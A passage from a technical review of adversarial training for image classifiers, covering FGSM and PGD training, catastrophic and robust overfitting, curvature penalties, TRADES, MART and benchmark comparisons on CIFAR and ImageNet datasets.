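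Tramèr and colleagues took some of the training perturbations from other, fixed networks, whose gradients training can't distort. For Inception v3, this reduced the highest error across a set of attacks computed on other networks from 40.8% to 33.4%, while the error on clean images rose from 22.0% to 24.2%. White-box attacks with a random step or several gradient steps still worked about as well as before. The method therefore helps mainly when the attacker can't see the weights.

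### Catastrophic overfitting

Masking can also appear suddenly. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that a network in FGSM training can become fairly robust and then lose all its robustness to PGD within a couple of epochs. They named this catastrophic overfitting. Their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, under 50-step PGD, show how much small changes to the training attack matter:

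| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original input | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The best FGSM version took 12 minutes to train, compared with 69 for PGD, which is why researchers have worked so hard to prevent the collapse.

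A second one-dimensional example shows how a network can resist FGSM but not PGD. Suppose the loss rises by 40δ − 200δ². The slope at the original input is 40, so the linear approximation predicts a rise of 8 at δ = 0.2. But the loss peaks at δ = 0.1, after rising by only 2, and returns to its original value at δ = 0.2. A full FGSM step overshoots the peak, but PGD can reach it with smaller steps.

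In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed network with FGSM at many step sizes. The network was trained at 8/255 and remained accurate at 6/255, but its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network resists only perturbations of about the size it was trained on.

### Why random starts help, and when they fail

Wong and colleagues thought random starts worked by making the training perturbations more varied. Without a random start, FGSM changes almost every pixel by exactly ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes.

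In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tested whether training needs pixel changes smaller than ε by modifying PGD-10 training so that every pixel moved by the full ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD-10 training, so the smaller changes weren't necessary.

They proposed that random starts help by making the perturbation shorter. The attack starts at a random point η, takes a step of size α and clips the result to the budget:

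δ = clip(η + α · sign(∇ₓL(x + η))), with each entry of η uniform between −ε and ε.

Some pixels start on the far side of the original value and don't reach the edge of the budget. For an input with d values, the expected l2 length is at most

√d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

With a random start and a step size of α = 1.25ε, the perturbation's length is about 0.89ε√d, compared with ε√d for plain FGSM. At ε = 8/255, the random start therefore has about the same effect on length as shortening the FGSM step to 7/255. Plain FGSM training reached 45.4% robust accuracy with that shorter step and 36.4% with the full step, compared with 45.6% for training with a random start. All three runs used early stopping to avoid a collapse. A shorter perturbation stays closer to the original input, where the linear approximation is more accurate.

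A random start helps only up to a point. In their experiments, it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. Longer training also brings the collapse back. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start delayed it from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) gives another explanation, that random starts help training recover after a collapse. Its main test used plain FGSM but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The network collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust, while ordinary random-start training failed after about 15,000 batches. This shows that recovering from collapses can be enough to produce a robust network, but not that random starts work by helping training recover.

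### The collapse in detail

Most studies measure robustness once per epoch, which is too seldom to see how the collapse develops. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches. PGD-10 accuracy fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while accuracy under FGSM stayed high. Most of the change took place between two neighbouring checkpoints:

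| Measurement | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 accuracy | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of 1 means the two attacks point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. Once the training attack points in a useless direction, the network is in effect training on clean images, which would explain the rise in clean accuracy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had recorded a similar collapse, in which PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to zero while FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

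In checkpoints saved every 50 batches, the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy dropped. Images that the network had classified with the smallest margins tended to lose robustness first.

### Weight drift and resetting

Pan explains the collapse as a drift of the weights that the training loss hardly registers. The evidence comes from comparing the current weights w with a moving average w̄, which training updates after each batch:

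w̄ ← 0.9995 w̄ + 0.0005 w

While the current weights collapsed, a network with the averaged weights kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44% to 46%. Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along this line, but 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared. If the loss is this flat, gradient descent does little to push the weights back. Random variation between batches can then carry them away, while averaging cancels much of this movement.

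The evidence for random drift is weaker than the evidence for the collapse. Pan's settings include strong label smoothing, which assigns part of the target probability to the wrong labels. With this smoothing, a perfect fit has a loss of about 1.5 and a uniform guess about 2.3, so a 7.5% change is a noticeable part of that range. Pan also says that the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent direction, which eventually shifts the average too. Pan made these measurements on plain FGSM, so random movement can't be the full explanation there.

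The proposed remedy is to reset the weights to their average when robustness drops:

1. After each epoch, measure PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images.
2. If it is more than 8 points below its best value so far, replace w with w̄.
3. Wait at least three epochs before another reset, and allow no more than five in total.

The threshold lies between the largest dip in healthy runs, 6.5 points, and the smallest first dip in a collapse, 9.6 points. The timing of the reset matters a lot. In one run, a threshold of 8 points gave a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.6%. A threshold of 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch, when the average had already deteriorated, and the final accuracy was 7.9%.

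Pan applied the reset to a stronger one-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none did with them, and AutoAttack accuracy with resets averaged 50.45%. But the reset took effect in only one run. The other seed that had collapsed without resets finished this time without one taking effect, so chance accounts for part of the improvement. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

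The method also did well on CIFAR-100, reaching 27.15% compared with 26.90% for multi-step training, but no resets took place, so this result is not evidence for or against them. When Pan applied resets to plain FGSM training, accuracy reached only 38.3%, because the average was no longer robust enough to return to.

### Abnormal examples and hidden triggers

Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, attributes the collapse to abnormal adversarial examples. These have a lower loss than the clean images they came from, although the attack is meant to raise it. Lin argues that training on these examples distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them, and that suppressing them prevents the collapse.

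This feedback is plausible, but abnormal examples probably don't start the collapse. When Teymourian and colleagues tracked several measurements through a collapse, the gradients lost their alignment before the share of abnormal examples changed. In the same study, AAER, which is designed to suppress these examples, reached only 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack on PathMNIST, a dataset of small microscope images of tissue.

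Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor attack. In such an attack, someone plants a pattern, the trigger, in the training images so that the network later responds to the pattern instead of the content. They argue that FGSM perturbations contain a weak trigger for each class. The perturbation depends on the true label, so a network could learn to infer the label from the perturbation.

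To test this explanation, Zhao and colleagues calculated the average perturbation for each class and added a training term that favours perturbations that differ from it. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, the term raised the final PGD-10 accuracy of random-start FGSM training from 0% to 34.0%. This supports the explanation, but the term could also help by making the perturbations more varied. They also found that the perturbations for different classes overlapped more after the collapse than before. This fits the explanation less well, because a trigger should make the classes' perturbations easier to tell apart. They reply that the trigger makes up only a small part of each perturbation.

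They also found that collapsed networks contain a few unusually large weights, and penalised these with

exp(|w − m| / m − 10) · |w − m|,

where m is the average absolute weight in the layer. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The penalty is negligible for ordinary weights and grows quickly once a weight differs from m by more than about ten times m. All three runs with the penalty stayed stable at 16/255.

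Pan found changes spread more widely through the network. Restoring the most-changed layers to their earlier state raised PGD-10 accuracy from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. The two findings may be compatible, since Zhao's team looked at single weights and trained with twice the budget. Large weights may help start the collapse even if removing them later doesn't reverse it.

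Each explanation comes with a remedy that prevented at least some collapses, so the success of the remedies can't show which explanation is right. The explanations are also partly compatible. The best-supported point they share is that the loss becomes strongly curved near the training images and the one-step attack stops finding harmful perturbations. Researchers still disagree about what starts this.

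### Penalising curvature

If curvature is the problem, training can penalise it directly. Four methods do this in different ways, and λ sets the strength of the penalty in each:

- **CURE** (curvature regularisation) takes a step of length h in the direction z of the gradient's sign, where z has length 1, and penalises the change in the gradient: λ‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖₂².
- **LLR** (local linearity regularisation) searches the budget for the perturbation δ at which the linear approximation is most wrong. The error there is E = |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇ₓL(x)|, and the penalty is λE + μ|δ·∇ₓL(x)|. The second term, with its own strength μ, keeps the slope small as well.
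- **ELLE** (efficient local linearity enforcement) picks two random points a and b within the budget and a random point c = (1 − t)a + tb between them. It penalises λ[L(c) − (1 − t)L(a) − tL(b)]², which is zero if the loss is linear.
- **GradAlign** compares the gradient at x with the gradient at a random point x + η within the budget, and penalises λ[1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))].

In the opening example, where the loss rises by 50δ², LLR measures an error of 2 at the edge of the budget. ELLE measures the same error if it samples the two ends and the midpoint. CURE needs a nonzero gradient, however small, to set its direction. The gradient then changes by 100h.

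CURE and LLR are alternatives to adversarial training, while ELLE and GradAlign add a penalty to FGSM training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who introduced GradAlign, point out that LLR's search takes about as much computation as PGD training, and that the stand-alone penalties had not produced more robust networks. GradAlign and CURE require double backpropagation, whereas ELLE needs only extra evaluations of the loss.

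GradAlign's reliability is in dispute. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported that it prevented the collapse even for large perturbations. But in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, all three GradAlign runs collapsed at 16/255 and ended with 0% robust accuracy, perhaps because the training settings differed.

A simpler method than GradAlign may also prevent the collapse. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) aligned the network's raw scores instead of its gradients, which halved the training time and improved on GradAlign's performance. They then removed the alignment and kept only the random noise added to the images, and this still prevented the collapse.

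### Stronger noise and adaptive steps

N-FGSM uses noise in a similar way. It starts from a point up to kε away from the original value of each pixel, commonly with k = 2, and doesn't clip the result to the budget:

δ = η + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x + η)), with each entry of η uniform between −kε and kε.

With k = 2, a pixel can move by as much as 3ε during training. The method treats the noise as a change to the training image, then applies a full attack to the changed image. It needs no extra gradient, so it takes about as long as ordinary FGSM training.

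SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, instead chooses the step size from the curvature. Let g be the input gradient, p its sign and H the Hessian:

1. Along p, the loss is approximately L + α‖g‖₁ + (α²/2)p·Hp. If it curves downwards, the peak is at α = −‖g‖₁ / (p·Hp).
2. After a step of size a, the gradient has become g′ ≈ g + aHp. Training computes g′ almost for free during the weight update.
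3. Combining the two gives the best step size, α⋆ = a / (1 − p·g′/‖g‖₁).

In the earlier example, where the loss rises by 40δ − 200δ², a step of 0.02 reduces the gradient from 40 to 32. The formula gives 0.02 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.1, which is exactly where the loss peaks.

In practice, SORA is less exact. It fixes the numerator at 0.02, takes the ratio from a moving average over earlier batches, and caps α⋆ at 2ε. Starting from a random point, it then draws a separate step size between 0 and α⋆ for each pixel value.

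Teymourian and colleagues tested the method with the same settings on several datasets. ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, and all the results below are for a budget of 8/255:

| Method | PathMNIST: clean | PathMNIST: AutoAttack | ImageNet-100: clean | ImageNet-100: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5% | 0.4% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 74.9% | 1.9% | 49.4% | 15.5% |
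| AAER | 81.4% | 1.9% | 48.3% | 17.2% |
| SORA | 84.9% | 35.5% | 57.3% | 18.6% |

SORA's large advantage on PathMNIST depends on the adaptive step. Without it, accuracy under the PGD-10 attack fell from 45.6% to 17.2%. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest permitted step almost throughout, so the adaptation made little difference. The competing methods used their published settings. Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings, but found none that worked well on PathMNIST without a large loss on other datasets.

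### A controlled comparison

Papers on fast training often use different networks and schedules, so their results are hard to compare. Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented over twenty methods in *FastAT Benchmark*, not including SORA, and trained them all for 100 epochs without extra data. The table gives the average and standard deviation over three seeds for ResNet-18 at 8/255. LIET is a one-step method that removes label information from the attack.

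| Method | Clean, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 | Minutes, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 117 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 43 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 25.37 ± 0.14% | 94 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 24.86 ± 0.46% | 32 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.7% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 21.42 ± 2.24% | 32 |
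| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 16.62 ± 0.54% | 33 |
| ELLE | 77.8% | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 21.21 ± 2.37% | 49 |

N-FGSM was nearly as robust as GradAlign and took about a third of the time, so it is the better choice at this budget. LIET came within half a point of PGD training. Pan and Yao also report that good one-step methods can beat PGD training, but on CIFAR-10 they beat only PGD without weight averaging, which scored 44.3%. The one-step methods all used averaging.

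Plain FGSM training may still have collapsed, even though it scored 37.28%. The benchmark averages the weights and keeps the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, so the selected checkpoint may come from before the collapse or have averaged weights that are still robust.

These safeguards failed for ELLE. Its accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27, which would fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Under 50-step PGD, the average was 47.19% with a deviation of 8.82, which would fit two runs near 52% and one near 37%. If so, the failed run looked moderately robust to PGD but had almost no robustness to AutoAttack. Choosing checkpoints by PGD-10 would then have favoured a network with masked gradients.

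A method can also be stable on one dataset but unstable on another. NuAT, which penalises changes in the network's outputs, reached 50.10 ± 0.18% on CIFAR-10 but 14.41 ± 3.29% on CIFAR-100.

### Warning signs during training

- **FGSM accuracy rises while PGD accuracy falls.** Wong and colleagues checked for this after each epoch with five-step PGD on a single batch. Ten steps are safer, because Pan recorded 86% accuracy under a three-step attack on a network that PGD-10 had already broken.
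- **Clean accuracy jumps by several points within an epoch**, or accuracy under FGSM exceeds clean accuracy.
- **The gradients at the start and end of the attack stop agreeing.** Teymourian and colleagues track the cosine between them, which needs almost no extra computation. In one run it began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated.
- **Attacks that should be weaker do more harm.** Examples are a smaller FGSM step, or a perturbation computed on a different network.
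- **Results vary widely between seeds, or AutoAttack accuracy is far below PGD accuracy.** Either can reveal a collapse that the validation scores missed.

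## Multi-step attacks and penalties on changed predictions

Multi-step attacks work better than one-step attacks on a curved loss, but they take several times as much computation. This section also covers penalties that compare a network's prediction on an attacked image with its prediction on the clean one.

### PGD training

PGD training attacks each batch with K steps of PGD from random starts, then updates the weights on the perturbed images. Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass, as does the weight update, so training takes about K + 1 times as long as ordinary training, or 11 times as long with PGD-10. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 for CIFAR-10 and 40 steps of 0.01 for MNIST, where ε was 0.3. They ran the attack only once per image in each batch, because every image gets a new random start in the next epoch.

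The argument for PGD is that training doesn't need the worst perturbation, only one that is about as bad. PGD runs from 100,000 random starts reached tightly clustered losses, which supports this. The perturbations they found lay about as far apart as random points in the budget, at angles close to 90°, so the loss around an image has many separate peaks of similar height. Some of the perturbations even pointed against the gradient at the original image, a direction that a one-step attack from that image would never take.

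On MNIST, the trained network had an accuracy of 98.8% on clean images, 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. The CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 45.8% against a 20-step attack computed on the network itself, 64.2% against an attack computed on a separately trained robust copy, and 86.0% against one computed on an ordinary copy.

PGD training also needs a larger network than ordinary training does. When Mądry and colleagues trained small MNIST networks against PGD, the networks ended up predicting the same digit for every image, even though they could learn the ordinary task. A boundary that keeps a distance ε from every image has to be more complicated than one that only separates the images.

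### Virtual adversarial training

Adversarial training requires true labels to identify wrong predictions. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, removed this requirement by using the network's current prediction in place of the label. Their method penalises the largest change in predicted probabilities that a small perturbation can cause, so it also works on unlabelled images.

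The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For probabilities p on the clean image and q on the altered one, it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ),

which is zero if the two predictions are the same and positive otherwise. The training objective is the ordinary loss on the labelled images plus α times the average worst-case divergence over all images, with perturbations of l2 length at most ε.

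An attack on this quantity can't start at the clean image. The divergence is zero there, which is its minimum, so its gradient is zero too. For small perturbations r it is approximately ½ r·Hr, where H is its Hessian, and the worst r points along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. The later version of the method, from Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, finds this direction without computing H:

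1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Move a tiny distance along d (10⁻⁶ in the experiments) and compute the gradient of the divergence there. This gradient is proportional to Hd.
3. Rescale it to length 1 and use it as the new d. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as needed.
4. Set r = εd, treat it as a constant, and train the network to keep its prediction at x + r close to its current prediction at x.

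This is power iteration, a standard way to find the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Miyato and colleagues found that one round was enough, so the method needs at most three times the computation of ordinary training.

Miyato et al. developed virtual adversarial training to improve accuracy on new images. On MNIST, it reduced test error from 1.11% to 0.64%, compared with 0.71% for adversarial training under an l2 budget and 0.79% under an l∞ budget. The gains were larger when labels were scarce. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and the rest unlabelled, the error was 14.87%, compared with 18.56% for the same penalty with random perturbations. The method is a good way to use unlabelled images, but these results provide little evidence of security, because it finds its perturbations with a single round of power iteration, which is a weak attack.

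### The TRADES decomposition

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned a similar penalty into a defence called TRADES. They started by splitting the robust error, the share of images that some permitted perturbation can cause the classifier to get wrong:

1. If the classifier gets the clean image wrong, the image counts as a robust error, because the attacker is allowed to change nothing. The share of such images is the natural error.
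2. If the classifier gets the clean image right, the image counts only if some permitted perturbation changes the prediction. The share of these images is the boundary error, since they all lie within ε of the decision boundary.
3. No image can belong to both groups, and together they include every robust error. Therefore

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Only the natural error needs a label to penalise it. An image can contribute to the boundary error only if its prediction changes, so a penalty on changed predictions covers all such cases. Both errors are yes-or-no counts, which gradient descent can't minimise, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with smooth losses. For two classes, they proved that the resulting bound on the robust error is the tightest that holds for every data distribution and classifier. For more classes, they use a practical version that the proof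 doesn't cover:

minimise over θ: the average of CE(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)).

Here f(x) is the list of predicted probabilities and CE is the cross-entropy. The weight β, which the paper writes as 1/λ, sets how much a changed prediction matters compared with a wrong one. Training is ordinary when β is near zero, while a very large β favours a classifier that gives almost the same prediction for every image. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0% to 81.7% and raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.5% to 44.7% to 50.6%.

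TRADES uses PGD to maximise the KL term, starting with a little Gaussian noise for the same reason that virtual adversarial training starts in a random direction. Unlike virtual adversarial training, it uses a multi-step attack, and its weight update can change the clean prediction as well as the adversarial one. Adversarial logit pairing is a related method that penalises the distance between the raw scores for the clean and adversarial inputs.

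### A TRADES loss by hand

The linear classifier from the earlier examples gave an image a margin of 3, and an l∞ attack with ε = 0.5 reduced it to 0.75. The predicted probabilities are then:

| | True class | Other class |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| Attacked image | 0.679 | 0.321 |

The cross-entropy on the clean image is −log 0.953 = 0.049. The divergence is

0.953 · log(0.953 / 0.679) + 0.047 · log(0.047 / 0.321) ≈ 0.232.

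Raising the margin to 5.25 instead would give a divergence of only 0.063, so lowering it is the worst case. The TRADES loss is 0.049 + 0.232 ≈ 0.28 with β = 1, and 0.049 + 6 × 0.232 ≈ 1.44 with β = 6. The loss in PGD training would be the cross-entropy on the attacked image, which is 0.39.

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) states that the TRADES objective is never smaller than Mądry's if β is at least 1. That is true for measures of difference that obey the triangle inequality, but the KL divergence doesn't, and in this example the TRADES loss with β = 1 is smaller than Mądry's.

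### How much TRADES improved robustness

Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, about 8/255, using 20 steps of PGD. The boundary error is the difference between the two accuracies:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on predictions changed by random noise | 94.64% | 0.15% | 94.49% |
| Ross and Doshi-Velez's gradient penalty | 95.34% | 0% | 95.34% |
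| Mądry's PGD training | 87.30% | 47.04% | 40.26% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% | 39.50% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 28.31% |

Comparing predictions is not enough by itself, since doing so with random noise gave almost no protection. Raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered the accuracy of TRADES with β = 6 by only 0.18 points, which suggests that the 20-step attack had nearly converged. An entry based on TRADES won the 2018 NeurIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge, in which attackers could see only the predicted labels.

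The gain of almost ten points that TRADES showed over PGD training depended heavily on when training stopped. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, stopped ordinary PGD training at its best point and measured 57.7% robust accuracy with Zhang's attack, slightly above the 56.6% reported for TRADES. The main advantage of TRADES is therefore that β controls the balance between the two errors.

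Its KL term may also work poorly on datasets with many classes. *THAT* (2021) argues that the many small probabilities in the sum then dominate the penalty. The paper instead compares the network's internal features on the clean and attacked images, using a measure that depends mostly on the largest features.

### MART and misclassified images

When the network misclassifies the clean image, the TRADES penalty can treat a change that corrects the answer as the worst case. Suppose the margin is −1, so the true class has a probability of 0.269, and the attack can move the margin to −3.25 or to 1.25. Moving it to 1.25 makes the answer correct but gives the larger divergence, 0.58 compared with 0.33.

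MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, attacks with the true label and increases the penalty on images that the network gets wrong. With p_y(x) as the probability of the true class, its loss is

BCE(f(x + δ), y) + λ · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)) · (1 − p_y(x)).

Boosted cross-entropy (BCE) adds a second term, −log(1 − the highest probability of any wrong class), to the usual cross-entropy on the attacked image. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) explains that this term widens the gap between the true class and the most probable wrong class. The original weight λ is 6, according to *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021).

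For the image with a margin of 3, the last factor is 0.047, and the weighted KL term adds about 0.07 to the loss. For the image with a margin of −1, the factor is 0.731 and the term adds about 1.45. This weighting directs training towards images that TRADES handles poorly. It would also put more weight on mislabelled training images, so MART is probably riskier for noisy data.

### Adversarial training as a penalty on the Jacobian

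Training a linear classifier against attacks is equivalent to penalising its weights. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) gives conditions under which a similar result holds for multi-step attacks on deep networks.

Let J be the Jacobian of the network's raw scores at x. For a small perturbation δ, the scores change by Jδ. The operator norm measures the largest possible change per unit of perturbation:

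‖J‖ₚ,q = the maximum of ‖Jv‖_q over all v with ‖v‖ₚ = 1.

If the network has a single output, J is one gradient and the norm is the dual norm from the linear case. With several outputs, the norm also accounts for how one perturbation changes all the scores together.

Roth and colleagues proved that PGD training is equivalent to adding a penalty on ‖J‖ₚ,q, computed by power iteration, under these conditions:

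- The budget is small enough that no ReLU unit switches on or off within it, so that the network is exactly linear there.
- The attack maximises the l_q norm of the change in the raw scores, and its budget uses the lp norm. Both p and q must be 1, 2 or ∞.
- The attack's step size tends to infinity.

In a linear region, the largest change that a perturbation of size ε can cause is ε‖J‖ₚ,q. To find it, PGD multiplies the perturbation by J on the forward pass and by the transpose of J on the backward pass, then rescales the result, as power iteration does. The infinite step size removes the influence of the previous position, which power iteration doesn't use.

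A small l2 example shows why more steps help. Suppose one input changes the first score by 3 per unit and another changes the second score by 2 per unit. A perturbation of length 1 split equally between the two inputs changes the scores by 2.55. After one round of power iteration the change is 2.86, and after two rounds it is 2.97, close to the maximum of 3. Real networks have thousands of inputs, so a single round can leave the change much further below the maximum.

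Standard PGD training does not meet these strict conditions, because it uses cross-entropy and finite steps, and its perturbation budget usually spans many linear regions of the network. Roth and colleagues argue that the result still holds approximately, because robust training makes the network nearly linear over the whole budget. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, networks trained with the Jacobian penalty were as robust to ten-step attacks as adversarially trained ones. Penalising the norms of the separate weight matrices hardly helped, since it limits sensitivity everywhere instead of near the data.

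Training on attacks and regularising are two ways to compute much the same penalty when the network is close to linear. They differ when the loss is curved, just as gradient penalties and PGD training do. Penalising changed predictions takes about as long as PGD training because it needs about as many passes through the network.

Roth and colleagues also use their result to explain why gradient penalties and FGSM training do poorly against multi-step attacks. Both methods correspond to a single round of power iteration. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gradient penalty of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues came close to PGD-3 training on networks with smooth activations.

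### Robust overfitting

Longer training usually does little harm to a network's accuracy on clean test images. In PGD training, it can substantially reduce robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. The table gives robust accuracy at the best point during training and at the end, with l∞ budgets of 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet:

| Dataset | Best | End of training |
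|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Near the end of training, the ImageNet figure varied widely between epochs, but the drop was still large. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked just after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100 of 200. Clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy was falling, so a designer who monitored only clean images would have missed the problem. Larger networks reached a higher peak in robust accuracy but also overfitted. With TRADES, robust accuracy fell from 55.0% to 49.4%.

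Despite the similar name, this is a different problem from catastrophic overfitting:

| | Catastrophic overfitting | Robust overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | usually within an epoch or two | over many epochs |
| Training attack | stops finding harmful perturbations | still works |
| Robustness on training images | collapses under a stronger attack | keeps rising |
| How to detect it | run PGD on training images | run PGD on held-out images |

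One-step training can suffer from both. When Rice and colleagues shortened the FGSM step to prevent a collapse, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell from 46.3% to 40.2%.

### Early stopping and averaged weights

The simplest remedy is to keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD on held-out images. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used them to choose a ResNet-18 checkpoint. It reached 53.1% accuracy under PGD on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set itself.

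They then tried common remedies for ordinary overfitting, each at its best setting:

| Remedy | Best | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| l1 penalty on the weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| l2 penalty on the weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout (hiding part of each image) | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images) | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 extra images with predicted labels | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Only the extra images clearly improved on early stopping, and they needed early stopping as well, because robust accuracy fluctuated strongly between epochs.

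Averaging the weights over training, with the same kind of moving average that Pan used to reverse collapses, improves PGD training. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, which already selected checkpoints on held-out images, averaging raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training by about six points on CIFAR-10 and five on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it added about 1% to the training time and lowered clean accuracy by three points.

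### Adversarial weight perturbation

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) tries to explain why robustness is lower on test images than on training images by measuring how sharply the loss changes with the weights. In its main example, a ResNet-18 variant trained for 200 epochs resisted PGD-10 on 84% of training images but only 43% of test images. As this gap widened during training, the adversarial loss also rose more steeply when the weights moved in a random direction. Early stopping gave the flattest loss, but it ended training when robust accuracy on the training set was only about 60%.

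The paper's method aims for a flat loss without stopping early. It trains the network to withstand the worst small change v to its weights as well as to its inputs:

minimise over w: the maximum over v of the average adversarial loss at w + v, with ‖vₗ‖ ≤ γ‖wₗ‖ for every layer l.

The limit is relative to the size of each layer because the absolute size of the weights can be misleading. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves the output unchanged. Each update has three steps:

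1. Run PGD to find the perturbed images.
2. Take one gradient step that raises their average loss by changing the weights from w to w + v.
3. Compute the training gradient at w + v, but apply the update to w.

Each image gets its own perturbation, whereas v has to raise the loss of the whole batch. The method adds one forward and one backward pass to each update, which is about 9% more computation with PGD-10. It also works with TRADES and MART, and the paper reports consistent gains in robustness with all of them. Flatness correlates with a smaller gap, and the gains from flattening the loss directly suggest that the link is at least partly causal.

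### When each method is worth its cost

The counts below use ten attack steps where a method needs a multi-step attack:

| Method | Passes per update | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 | no attacker |
| Virtual adversarial training | 6 | few labels, many unlabelled images |
| PGD training | 22 | a dependable defence when training time allows |
| TRADES | about 24 | choosing the balance between natural and boundary error |
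| MART | about 24 | clean labels, but many misclassified images |
| Weight perturbation | 2 extra | long training runs with a large gap between training and test robustness |
| Averaged weights | none extra | nearly any robust training |

Early stopping and averaged weights are worth trying first because they take little computation and can matter as much as the choice of loss. A designer with limited time can then try a good one-step method before PGD. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, Pan and Yao found that the one-step method LIET reached 19.9% accuracy under AutoAttack after 3.2 hours, compared with 19.8% after 7.9 hours for PGD with averaged weights. PGD training is more attractive when the budget is large or the data is unfamiliar. One-step methods are more likely to collapse on unfamiliar data, and a failed run could use up the time they save.

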